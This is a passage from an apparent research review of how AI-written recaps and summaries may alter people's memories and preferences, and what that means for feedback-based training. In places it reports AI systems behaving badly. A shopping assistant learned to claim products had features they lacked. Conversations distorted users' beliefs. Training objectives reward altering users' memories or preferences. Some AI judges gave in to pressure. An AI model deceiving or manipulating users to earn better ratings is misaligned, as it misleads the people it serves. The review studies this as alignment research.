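A little algebra gives an idea of the harm alone. Suppose first that the summary influences people whether or not they remember the sign. A share f of participants answer from the summary, and the rest answer from their own memory, with accuracy p:

Accurate summary: f + (1 − f) × p = 0.836

Misleading summary: (1 − f) × p = 0.448

Subtracting the second line from the first gives f = 0.388, and p is then about 0.73. So about 73 per cent of people would have been right without a summary.

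Alternatively, the summary may have influenced only people who had forgotten the sign. In that case, the same results imply that 28 per cent of people remembered the sign and always answered correctly. Of the other 72 per cent, a little over half followed the summary and the rest guessed. Without a summary, everyone who had forgotten would have guessed, and about 64 per cent of all participants would have been right.

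| | Summary influences anyone | Summary influences only people who forgot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a summary | 73% | 64% |
| Gain from an accurate summary | 10 points | 19 points |
| Loss from a misleading summary | 28 points | 19 points |

Both versions fit the published percentages exactly, and in the second, nobody loses a memory they still had. The misleading summary may only have filled a gap, though news coverage tended to describe it as overwriting what people had seen. The researchers could test this by asking some participants to choose between the original sign and a third one that no summary mentioned. If the original memory survives, people who read the misleading summary should do as well on that question as everyone else.

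Whether AI output changes an existing memory or fills a gap may not matter much for preferences at first. In the food experiments, people who only believed an event had happened showed about the same change in liking as people who remembered it, so filling a gap could be enough. The difference matters more for correcting the error. If the original memory is still there, a reminder might bring it back, but a person who has forgotten how a day went can only replace one outside account with another.

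The experiment also provides a small clue about the effect of omissions, which were most of what the AI systems produced. Khusainov reports that the summaries didn't mention the time of day, yet 96.6 per cent of people correctly recalled that the accident happened in daylight. So people can remember a detail that a summary leaves out, at least for a day or two. Daylight is easy to remember, though, and the researchers didn't compare these people with others whose summary mentioned it. They also didn't test whether leaving the collision out of a summary makes people less likely to remember it. If it doesn't, a recap without the ferry would have to work by keeping the ferry from coming to mind when the user chooses.

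### Labels, warnings and checking

Sim and colleagues told some participants that an AI system had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Among those who read the misleading version, 46.3 per cent of the AI group and 43.4 per cent of the transcriber group identified the right sign. People's trust in AI and how often they used chatbots made no detectable difference either.

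The label may still have helped a little. If the four groups were about equal in size, the label's true effect could be anywhere from 12 points of harm to 18 points of benefit. But even an 18-point benefit would close less than half the gap between the misleading and accurate summaries. Chan and colleagues' results also suggest that knowing the source doesn't protect people much, since people in both chatbot groups knew they were talking to an AI system. Those who considered AI trustworthy were no more likely to form false memories than those who didn't.

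One reason may be source confusion, which BBC Science Focus' *AI has probably already faked one of your memories* compares to a tag fading from a memory. Someone can read "written by AI" at the top of a summary and later remember only the yield sign it mentioned. People even lose track of what AI contributed to their own work. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote them out, sometimes with AI support. A week later, they made mistakes about which ideas and texts they had produced alone.

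A label shows people who wrote the text, but it doesn't warn them to expect errors or help them find any. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested stronger safeguards with 432 people. Participants read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report about it. Errors in the report distorted their memory and perceptions of the incident. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the same researchers report that two safeguards gave partial protection, one of which was having people actively review the report.

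Reviewing a recap can help only while the reader still remembers enough to notice a mistake. A traveller who checks a recap on the journey home might notice that it leaves out the ferry. A year later, the traveller might have only the photographs to check it against, and the assistant selected those too. By then, a link to all the original photographs and messages would probably help more than a label, though none of these experiments tested such a link.

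### Whether AI does worse than a person

The comparison in Sim and colleagues' experiment is also the best evidence on whether misinformation from AI is more harmful than the same misinformation from a human. People read the same text, described as coming from either AI or a human, and their accuracy differed by only three points. Because ChatGPT wrote the text in both cases, the comparison tests the effect of people's beliefs about the source, not whether AI writes more convincingly.

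Chan and colleagues had no human interviewer in their experiment, so they can't tell whether a police officer who gave the same feedback would have misled people as often. They cite an earlier experiment in which a social robot gave people false words before a memory test. The robot's influence was comparable to a human's, and 77 per cent of the false words turned up as errors in people's memories.

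The more plausible concern is how often AI could influence people's memories, since none of this evidence suggests that they are especially vulnerable to it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had to edit photographs by hand and win participants' trust in carefully planned interviews, and that AI can automate much of that work. A friend who remembers a holiday differently may bring it up once or twice a year, while an assistant could produce a recap every month and answer questions about it each time. If repetition and confirmation are what make a conversation effective at changing memories, an assistant would have many more chances to provide both.

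### How long the errors last

Chan and colleagues' study had the longest follow-up of a false memory in these experiments, at one week. Sim and colleagues tested people right after they read the summary, so their result measures only the immediate effect. Testing so soon probably also made the effect larger. SmarterArticles describes a set of 1978 experiments, with 1,242 participants, in which Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns used slides of a similar accident and the same two signs. Misleading information had a larger effect when people received it just before the test than just after the event.

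Holiday recaps often have similar timing. They can arrive months after the trip, when the traveller has forgotten many details, and an assistant may produce one just as the user starts planning the next trip. A recap could then affect a choice without having a lasting effect on memory, because a daily rating or a yearly booking depends on what the person believes at the time.

### Lived experience and enjoyment

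Elizabeth Loftus, who worked on three of these experiments, told Longreads (2026) that AI-generated images or video could contaminate a person's memory. These studies make that plausible, but their participants had watched a robbery, seen an animated accident, looked at photographs or read a text, rather than lived through the events. People usually know more about their own holidays than about a stranger's robbery, and they can draw on memories of smells, conversations and physical sensations. That should make false details easier to reject. But people may trust an album of their own photographs more than a questionnaire about a crime, and they have less reason to be on their guard.

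None of the experiments measured how much people liked what they remembered or asked them to choose between options on the basis of it. Some measured other attitudes or judgements.

| Experiment | What people first saw or read | Closest measure to a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Video of a robbery | Mood after the video; willingness to recommend the AI |
| *Slip Through the Chat* | Article | None; memory and confidence only |
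| *Synthetic Human Memories* | Photographs | None; memory and confidence only |
| Sim and colleagues | Animated accident | Trust in AI |
| Spearing and colleagues | Account of domestic violence | Perceptions of the incident |

Chan and colleagues recorded people's mood before asking the misleading questions, so the mood data can't show whether those questions changed how people felt about the video. The study by Spearing and colleagues comes closer to showing such a change, because a person's view of an incident is a judgement as well as a memory. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) also collected judgements of this kind, after having people watch a robbery video and write down what they recalled with the help of either an ordinary GPT chatbot or one with standardised instructions. The two groups judged the people in the video differently. However, judging how much someone is to blame for a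 robbery is quite different from wanting to return to a place.

AI summaries can change what people want when memory isn't involved. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports research from the University of California, San Diego, in which 83.7 per cent of people intended to buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews, compared with 52.3 per cent after reading what a person had written. These readers were learning about a product, not recalling their own experience of it. A holiday recap could likewise persuade by making a destination sound attractive, without changing the user's memory of the trip.

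An experiment would have to separate the effect of changed memories from that of ordinary persuasion. Researchers could take people on a day trip and have them rate it during the day. Some weeks later, one group would read an accurate AI recap of their trip and another a flattering one. A third would read equally flattering material about the same place, described as another visitor's day, and a fourth would read nothing. Everyone would then rate how much they had enjoyed their own day and choose between a similar trip and a different one. If the flattering recap changed choices no more than the other visitor's story did, ordinary persuasion could explain the result. If it changed them more, and also raised people's ratings of their own day, changed memories would be the more likely cause.

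## Studies of the human feedback used to train AI systems

Several studies have measured how stable people's judgements are and how well a reward model performs when some of its training labels are wrong, but no study appears to have tested whether altered memories affect the data that developers train on.

### How much each kind of feedback relies on memory

| Feedback | What the person has to recall | How an altered memory could affect it |
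|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers on the screen | Usually nothing | Only if the person judges the answers by their own past |
| Rating a finished conversation | How the earlier parts went | A closing summary could change how the whole conversation seems |
| Reporting later how advice turned out | The advice, what they did and how it went | Recaps and discussions can intervene before the report |
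| Stating lasting preferences | Often years of experience | One false memory could influence many later answers |

The concern that AI systems could shift preferences by altering memories applies least to paid annotators who compare two answers to a stranger's question, because they can see everything they need to make the comparison. A user choosing between two holiday plans can also see both, but judges them by remembering earlier trips.

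Even judgements that need no recall are fairly unstable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) showed people pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. A changed judgement is therefore poor evidence that someone's memory has changed.

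Rating a whole conversation relies more on memory, especially if it is a hundred messages long and the user doesn't reread it. If the peak-end rule applies here, the most striking message and the last one will count for too much. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, found that users tended to give favourable ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Memory may not be the reason, since flattery can please people immediately.

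When people report how advice turned out, they rely on memories that may be days or months old. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that collects such reports. The extension asks users to rate a chatbot conversation at the end. If it later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation, it asks whether they would now rate the conversation differently. Eight people used it for two weeks, producing 182 conversations and 71 follow-ups. Their trust in the chatbot's answers changed between the two ratings (p = 0.045), mostly downwards. They said they had checked other sources or looked at the options again, so at least some of the later ratings drew on better information.

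Some assistants tailor their replies to a user's lasting preferences. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study of 992 people, compared assistants that used past conversations with assistants that used a survey completed in advance. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* combined the two approaches. ChatGPT drafted a profile of each participant from earlier sessions, and the participant could edit it and add events from the past month. Someone who checks such a profile is reading an AI-written summary of their own past and may not spot every mistake. In the Swedish experiments on political opinions, people did not correct about half of the altered answers.

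A mistaken profile of a user would first affect the replies that user receives. It would affect a shared reward model only if the developer also trained on the user's choices, and the user might reject replies that relied on the mistake. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* didn't automatically favour personalised answers. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer that used their profile in 38.7 per cent of comparisons and the one that ignored it in 41.9 per cent.

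### Annotators who don't notice a swapped choice

For the choice-blindness test, Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of AI answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After half the choices, Wu showed participants only the answer they had selected, on a second page, and asked for their reasons. Four times per participant, Wu instead showed the answer they had rejected.

Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9 per cent), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star but, after the swap, praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate. The rejected answer wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

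Failing to object is different from misremembering, however. Wu used AI raters, with some manual checking, to work out which answer each justification described.

| Justification | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9% |
| Described the answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the substituted answer | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

Participants clearly adopted the substitute in only about a fifth of their justifications. More than a third of the justifications fitted the original choice, perhaps because those participants wrote from memory and barely looked at the page. Forty per cent of participants showed some awareness that something was wrong, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards.

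Wu's argument that people who notice a swap but don't object still corrupt the training signal would hold only if the swap changed the label. In ordinary annotation, the platform records the label when the annotator makes the choice, and nobody swaps anything. Even in Wu's experiment, participants had already made their choices when the swapped page appeared. The 91 per cent therefore measures how poorly people keep track of their choices between unfamiliar texts, not how many labels are wrong.

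The result would matter more to a developer who asked annotators to explain or confirm their old labels. Wu acknowledges that professional platforms often keep both answers visible, which should make mistakes easier to catch. Wu cites the earlier choice-blindness experiments as evidence that swaps change preferences, but didn't ask these annotators to choose again.

Replacing people with AI judges would remove personal memories from the process, but AI judges can be misled or pressured. Wu told fifteen language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 per cent of the time. When Wu instead described their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91 per cent of the time.

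### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons from the same public dataset after reversing some of the labels at random. The smaller model had 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and the larger had 2 billion. Wu measured the strength of the reward signal by the average gap between a model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers in pairs it hadn't seen. The gap halved for the smaller model when about 16 per cent of the labels were reversed, and for the larger one when about 33 per cent were.

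The usual test of a reward model is accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two answers as the annotators did. Accuracy hardly changed. With the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10 per cent of labels were wrong, 2.5 points at 20 per cent and 4.5 points at 30 per cent. A developer who monitored only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains much of this pattern. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B. The reward difference that fits their choices is ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39. If a fraction s of the labels flips at random, the share for A becomes

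0.8 × (1 − s) + 0.2 × s = 0.8 − 0.6s

With 22 per cent of labels flipped, answer A is preferred in about 67 per cent of them. The reward difference falls to about 0.69, half its value without the flips, which is the right estimate for the noisier data. A stays ahead until half the labels are wrong, so a model can still rank the answers correctly below that rate.

Halving all the rewards while keeping the same penalty for moving away from the starting model has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so training improves the model less. Wu tested something similar by generating 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and picking the one that each reward model scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then judged the chosen answers. The benefit of choosing answers this way shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, and disappeared at 50 per cent, where the labels contain no information.

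However, random errors are a poor model of altered memories. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer plan B and 40 prefer plan A. If 15 per cent of their labels flip at random, B still leads by 57 to 43. But if a flattering recap of an earlier trip moves 15 users from B to A, A leads by 55 to 45, and the reward model learns to rank A above B. Reversing the order this way takes fewer wrong labels than Wu needed to halve the signal in either model.

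A memory effect should also matter most where people were nearly undecided, and Wu found that errors in close comparisons do more damage. In one test, Wu reversed 30 per cent of the labels, choosing the pairs with the smallest score gaps. The smaller model then disagreed with the version trained on the original labels on 40 per cent of test pairs, compared with 20 per cent when Wu reversed the same number at random.

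Developers can't use Wu's thresholds to decide how many altered memories they can safely ignore. However, false memories may have only a small effect on preferences. In the pooled food experiments, the average shift was enough to move an even split to about 53 per cent. A shift of that size would reverse the ranking of options only where they were already almost tied.

### People who contradict their own ratings

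Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many answers in feedback data don't reflect a real preference. People may answer because a form requires it, or make up their minds on the spot. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, the researchers found 44 cases in which a person's ratings of the same reply to the same message differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases don't show how common such inconsistency is.

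Ghafouri and colleagues analysed PluriHarms, a dataset by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) in which 100 people each rated how harmful they found the same 150 requests to an AI system, from 0 to 100. They gave each person an inconsistency score and repeatedly drew groups of five to see whether the majority rated a request as harmful. They report that removing the more inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of requests.

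The headline figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which reports 17 reversals when the groups included only the more consistent half and 11 when they included only the less consistent half. If the analysis covered all 150 requests, 17 reversals would be 11.3 per cent and the combined 28 would be 18.7 per cent, so the headline figure may combine two separate comparisons.

A more serious problem is that the inconsistency score can make careful annotators look inconsistent. It measures how much a person's ratings vary between different requests on the same theme, such as self-harm, relative to that person's ratings in general. Nobody rated the same request twice, and Li and colleagues deliberately included requests that ranged from harmless to dangerous, so a careful annotator should rate them differently. For example, someone who gives 10 to a harmless question about self-harm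 and 90 to a dangerous one can look less consistent than someone who gives both 80.

This could also explain why the "consistent" annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average. They may have been less willing to recognise that some requests on an alarming theme were harmless. Li and colleagues also aimed to take nearly two-thirds of the requests from the middle of the range, where a small change in who votes can easily change the result.

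Better evidence of instability comes from three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7 per cent of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. Wording alone can therefore shift people's judgements substantially without changing their memories.

### Feedback after the outcome

A user who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose using a separate AI model to simulate what the user would do and what would happen next, then showing people this simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

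The researchers tested this with shopping assistants. A simulated customer needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about three options. They scored each outcome −1 if the product lacked the feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. They also converted satisfaction ratings to a scale from −1 to 1.

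When trained on immediate feedback, one model earned an almost perfect satisfaction rating of 0.97, while its average purchase score was −0.71. It had learned to tell customers that products had features they lacked. After training with simulated outcomes, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the purchase score rose to 0.18. Another language model acted as the judge in this training. In a separate check with ten scenarios, the judge preferred the same shop as the human majority every time.

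Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use the trained assistants.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before seeing the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after seeing the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both assistants until they learned whether the product met their needs. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward misleading advice.

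Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much of the future a judge needs to see. It assumes that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula, that the reward at each step has an upper and a lower limit, and that each later step counts for less by a factor γ. If the judge sees N steps of consequences, the unseen remainder can change the comparison by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

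The longer developers wait before asking for feedback, the closer it gets to the feedback of someone who could see everything, and the remaining error shrinks exponentially. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the upper limit on the error is 9 for immediate feedback, about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50.

### When people misremember the outcome

The theorem assumes that the judge has an accurate view of what happened during those N steps. Liang and colleagues expect judgements of experienced outcomes to be less uncertain than predictions, and therefore harder to influence. That is reasonable when the outcome is a missing feature on a television, but less so when it is how much someone enjoyed something, as Braun's experiment with spiked orange juice and advertisements showed.

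Suppose a recap adds an amount m to the remembered value of one trip. The judge then compares the two trips with m added to one of them. Waiting longer doesn't remove m, and may make the problem worse by leaving more time for recaps. The table continues the example above, treats each step as a day, and assumes that m grows by 0.02 a day (an invented rate).

| Days before asking | Largest error from unseen consequences | Error from altered memory | Largest total error |
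|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 |
| 20 | 1.09 | 0.40 | 1.49 |
| 37 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 1.22 |

Under these assumptions, the best time to ask is after about five weeks. After that, the judge learns little more about the consequences, but their memory keeps drifting. If memory drifted more slowly, the best time would be later, but there would still be one.

The simulated version of the method largely avoids this problem. Participants saw the outcome on the screen and rated it in the same session, which typically took five minutes, so they had little to remember. A simulation can show that a television lacks 8K resolution, but it could not easily show how much a particular person would enjoy a week by the sea. A developer would probably have to ask people who had been there, and they would answer from memory. If training also gave the assistant credit for their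 answers, it could get better ratings by improving the memory, a concern that also arises in formal models of objectives based on people's later judgements.

Ratings given in hindsight also fail when people never discover that something went wrong. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations and found signs in about 0.05 per cent of them that a user had adopted a distorted belief. Most of these users went on believing it. But some people who sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude soon regretted it. A delayed rating would probably detect the regretted messages but miss most of the distorted beliefs. A user who now remembers trip A as a 9 would also have no reason to give a low rating.

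### Other ways to collect feedback

Asking people for ratings during the experience is the most direct protection against altered memory. A developer who had the user's original ratings of 6 and 8 would at least know that the 9 came later. But ratings made at the time can't reflect later consequences, such as a surprise hotel bill. Gebreegziabher and colleagues therefore keep both the first rating and the follow-up, without assuming that either is correct. The reason for a change can help developers decide how to treat it. A lower rating after the user has checked the facts is probably an improvement, while a higher one just after a flattering recap, with no new information, deserves suspicion.

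The full set of original messages and photographs could remind a user of the missed ferry before they give a rating, though it can't fully restore how the wait felt. Keeping these records creates a privacy risk. The extension by Gebreegziabher and colleagues stores browsing history on the user's computer and uploads history from a limited period only if the user agrees.

Repeating questions can identify people who answer almost at random. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that repeating 5 per cent would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repetition will not detect a stable false memory, however, because the person will give the same wrong answer each time. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly call consistency necessary but not sufficient for a valid answer.

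To detect altered memories, a developer would need to ask users what they remember before and after a recap and compare their answers with those of users who saw no recap. If a recap moved an even split in users' later choices to 53 per cent, the developer would need about 4,400 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A company with millions of users could reach that number more easily than a psychology laboratory could.

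Confidence ratings may help to identify unstable judgements. In the repeat test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people gave the same answer 74 per cent of the time when they had called one response much better, and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better. The test had only 75 comparisons, so this difference could be due to chance. But the researchers considered the weaker preferences unreliable and left them out when they tested their reward model.

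Confidence ratings are much less useful after a memory has changed, since people shown a doctored photograph can vividly remember choosing a substitute brand. The Swedish participants, however, had been less sure of the opinions they later accepted changes to. Developers may therefore learn more by collecting confidence ratings before the assistant produces a recap, when the ratings can indicate which preferences the recap is most likely to change.

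## Formal models of when training rewards altering a user's memory

If developers score an AI system on what people say about an outcome afterwards, the system can raise its score either by improving the outcome or by making people remember it more favourably. Whether training favours changing people's memories depends on which judgements count towards the score and when people make them.

The standard model for training an agent is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action, which changes the state of the world and earns a reward set by a fixed reward function. Training searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward on average over a set number of steps, known as the horizon.

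Carroll and colleagues' dynamic reward Markov decision process models a person whose reward function can change. The person has a cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The developer therefore has to decide which evaluation counts when the person would judge the same action differently before and after a change. Treating θ as part of the state of the world doesn't avoid this decision, because the developer still has to choose a reward formula that favours one evaluation over the other.

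### The conspiracy example

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist from the next step on, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob rates being shown a conspiracy theory at −100 and being left alone at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates the same two actions at +100 and −100 respectively.

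The table compares doing nothing with showing Bob conspiracy theories at every step. Initial evaluation scores each step by Bob's original outlook, real-time evaluation by his outlook at that step, and final evaluation by his outlook at the end.

| Steps | Do nothing (any evaluation) | Always influence, initial evaluation | Always influence, real-time evaluation | Always influence, final evaluation |
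|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | −200 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | −300 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | −1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

Under real-time evaluation, the system loses 100 points on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so influencing Bob yields a net gain from the third step. Under final evaluation, influencing him yields a net gain immediately, because the converted Bob approves in retrospect of everything, including his own conversion.

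Evaluating outcomes by Bob's initial preferences protects him only because he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Collecting new feedback may not help, since Bob would repeat that he wants more conspiracy theories.

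A stronger objection than −100, which might be warranted if Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist, only delays the result. At −1,000 for the first step, influence raises total reward from the thirteenth step instead of the third. Carroll and colleagues add that if the original Bob could raise his objection to match the horizon, the converted Bob could raise his approval in response, and this could continue indefinitely.

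A second example uses the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but she is glad of it when she is energetic. Many people would accept the trainer's influence more readily than the conspiracy theories. A formula that contains only the rewards gives the same result for both, so deciding which kinds of influence are legitimate also requires ethical judgment.

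### Measuring influence against doing nothing

People change their minds without any help from AI, so Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if it changes how their cognitive state is likely to develop, compared with a policy of doing nothing. A training objective creates an influence incentive if all of the best policies for that objective influence the person, not just some.

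The definition of an influence incentive includes side effects. If a developer rewards a system only for acting unpredictably, and the resulting behaviour happens to change what users want, this counts as an influence incentive even though the change in users doesn't increase the system's reward. Some earlier definitions counted only cases in which the system scores better because it changed the person.

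For memory, the natural baseline is a person who forgets and reconstructs the past without an assistant. Accurately reminding a user that they missed a ferry would therefore count as influence if they would otherwise have forgotten, so the definition can't distinguish restoring a memory from distorting one.

### Why neither a long nor a short horizon is safe

Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, real-time evaluation leads to influence over a long enough horizon. The theorem assumes that the person starts in one of two possible cognitive states, that a particular action the system can reach moves them permanently to the other, and that nothing happens by chance. If the highest long-run average reward per step that the system could earn is greater with influence than without it, then beyond some horizon every best policy influences the person.

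The proof relies on influence requiring only a one-off loss of reward. However much reward the system gives up to reach the new cognitive state, the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, while the higher average reward continues. Because there are only finitely many simple policies to compare, some horizon is long enough for influence to beat all the policies that avoid it.

Because of the permanence condition, the theorem fits a false memory that nobody ever corrects quite well, but not one that fades or that a later visit contradicts. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case either, since he returns to his old outlook if the system does nothing, but the system can prevent that return by continuing to influence him. A monthly recap could maintain a memory in the same way.

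Shortening the horizon rules out plans that need many steps and leaves less time for influence to gain more reward than it gives up. It can also leave out the harm that influence does later. Clickbait gets an immediate click but reduces trust afterwards, so it can be the best policy over one step and a poor one over many. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon might reward encouraging addictive use, which takes more time to develop.

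A system can also have a longer horizon than it appears to. Suppose a recommender picks videos one at a time, based on which it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and the developer keeps retraining it on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate enough predictions and a stable environment, this process eventually produces the policy that is best for the whole session. Similarly, a recap tool that picks captions by predicting whether the user will book another trip could learn to change memories without planning more than one step ahead.

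There is some sign that chatbot developers are interested in longer-term measures. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper by Meta researchers, lists whether someone returns the next day as a possible training signal. The researchers chose "love" reactions partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. But they found very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, much harder to predict. In the system that Nie and colleagues describe, reinforcement learning starts from a fixed conversation history and improves only the next reply, so the model gets no direct credit for anything the user does later.

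### Eight objectives and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might use when preferences can change.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's outlook at each step | Often rewards moving people into outlooks that give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person's outlook at the end, applied to every step | Gives the system free rein, because earlier objections don't count |
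| Initial reward | The person's outlook at the start | Can lock people in, and can still change them in ways they later dislike |
| Natural shifts reward | The outlooks the person would have had without the system | Can still cause harmful influence, and gives up on helping people's outlooks improve |
| Constrained real-time reward | The outlook at each step, but only for policies that leave its development unchanged | Often permits little except doing nothing |
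| Myopic reward | The current outlook, for the next step only | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One outlook chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every outlook the person could have | Often permits only doing nothing |

ParetoUD accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it rules out any policy if another is better for one version of the person and no worse for the rest.

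Initial reward can still favor changing the person, which is easy to miss because its target is fixed. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would be miserable as one. The system can satisfy his original ambition only by turning him into someone who hates his life and values each step as a poet at −10.

Real-time reward can even override a preference that never changes. Suppose a person gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, but after being influenced gives them 25 and 20. The person still prefers being left alone and has only started scoring both options higher. Over two steps, however, doing nothing earns 10 points, while influencing the person first and then leaving them alone earns 25. An assistant could exploit this by making users feel warmly about their past in general, if they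 then rated everything more highly.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that matching the objectives to real training takes some interpretation. Ordinary RLHF resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, because annotators judge a reply after reading all of it. It resembles myopic reward if the whole reply counts as one step. Recollection-based feedback fits final reward more naturally, since people judge an experience after a period in which the system could have changed how they remember it.

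### Adding memory to the model

Carroll and colleagues don't model memory separately, but their definition of a cognitive state is broad enough to include it. The following extension uses the invented numbers from the trip example. The user's cognitive state is now how much they remember enjoying each trip. The assistant recommends one of the trips and may later produce a flattering recap of trip A, but it has too little material to make one for trip B.

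| Assistant's plan | Rating during the trip | Rating months later |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend trip A, no recap | 6 | 6 |
| Recommend trip A, flattering recap | 6 | 9 |
| Recommend trip B, no recap | 8 | 8 |

If training scores the assistant on the later rating, the best plan is trip A with the recap, by 9 to 8. This objective creates an influence incentive because every other plan scores lower. If training instead uses the rating made during the trip, the best plan is trip B, by 8 to 6.

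A developer could also take a weighted average of the two ratings. If the later rating has weight w, trip A with the recap scores 6 + 3w, and trip B scores 8 regardless of w. Trip A scores higher only if w is above two-thirds, so in this example the developer could remove the problem by giving at least a third of the weight to ratings made at the time.

The result also depends on the recap being possible for only one trip. If a recap could add 3 points to either, trip B would reach the top of the scale and the assistant would recommend it. Training would still reward the flattery, but the user would go on the better trip. The assistant recommends the worse trip only when a recap can raise its remembered rating by over 2 points more than it can raise the other's. That could happen if the worse trip produced beautiful photographs and the better one was a relaxed week with few pictures.

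Real-time evaluation would also count the enjoyment people get from looking back. Suppose the user recalls the trip k times, enjoying each recollection as much as they remember enjoying the trip. If each recollection counts as much as the trip itself, trip A with the recap totals 6 + 9k and trip B totals 8 + 8k, so trip A has the higher total after more than two recollections. If each counts only a hundredth as much, it takes more than 200, but the small repeated gain still eventually outweighs the one-off loss, as in the theorem.

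### When repeated trips undo the advantage

A flattering recap helps the assistant most if the user never repeats the trip. Suppose instead that the user takes trip A every year, that their actual enjoyment is 6 each time, and that they judge the trip by averaging all the visits they remember. The table shows their average remembered rating for trip A, which must exceed 8 for them to prefer it to trip B.

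| Visits to A | First visit recapped | First visit recapped and five times as likely to come to mind as any other | Every visit recapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 9.0 |

With a single recap and equally memorable visits, trip A loses its lead on the second visit. If the first visit is especially vivid, the lead lasts until the fourth. If the assistant recaps every visit and the user keeps believing the recaps, ordinary experience never corrects the mistake.

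Training over several trips can therefore penalize a misleading recap, much as a longer horizon penalizes clickbait. If the assistant recaps only the first visit, and that visit is as memorable as the later ones, the later ratings for trip A add up to 23.5 over three years, compared with 24 for trip B. But an assistant could reach 25 by recommending trip A once, with a recap, and then trip B twice. It could score even higher by sending the user somewhere new each year and making each place seem like a 9. In this model, a longer horizon helps only if users return to the same places or learn to distrust the recaps.

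### Training on feedback from users

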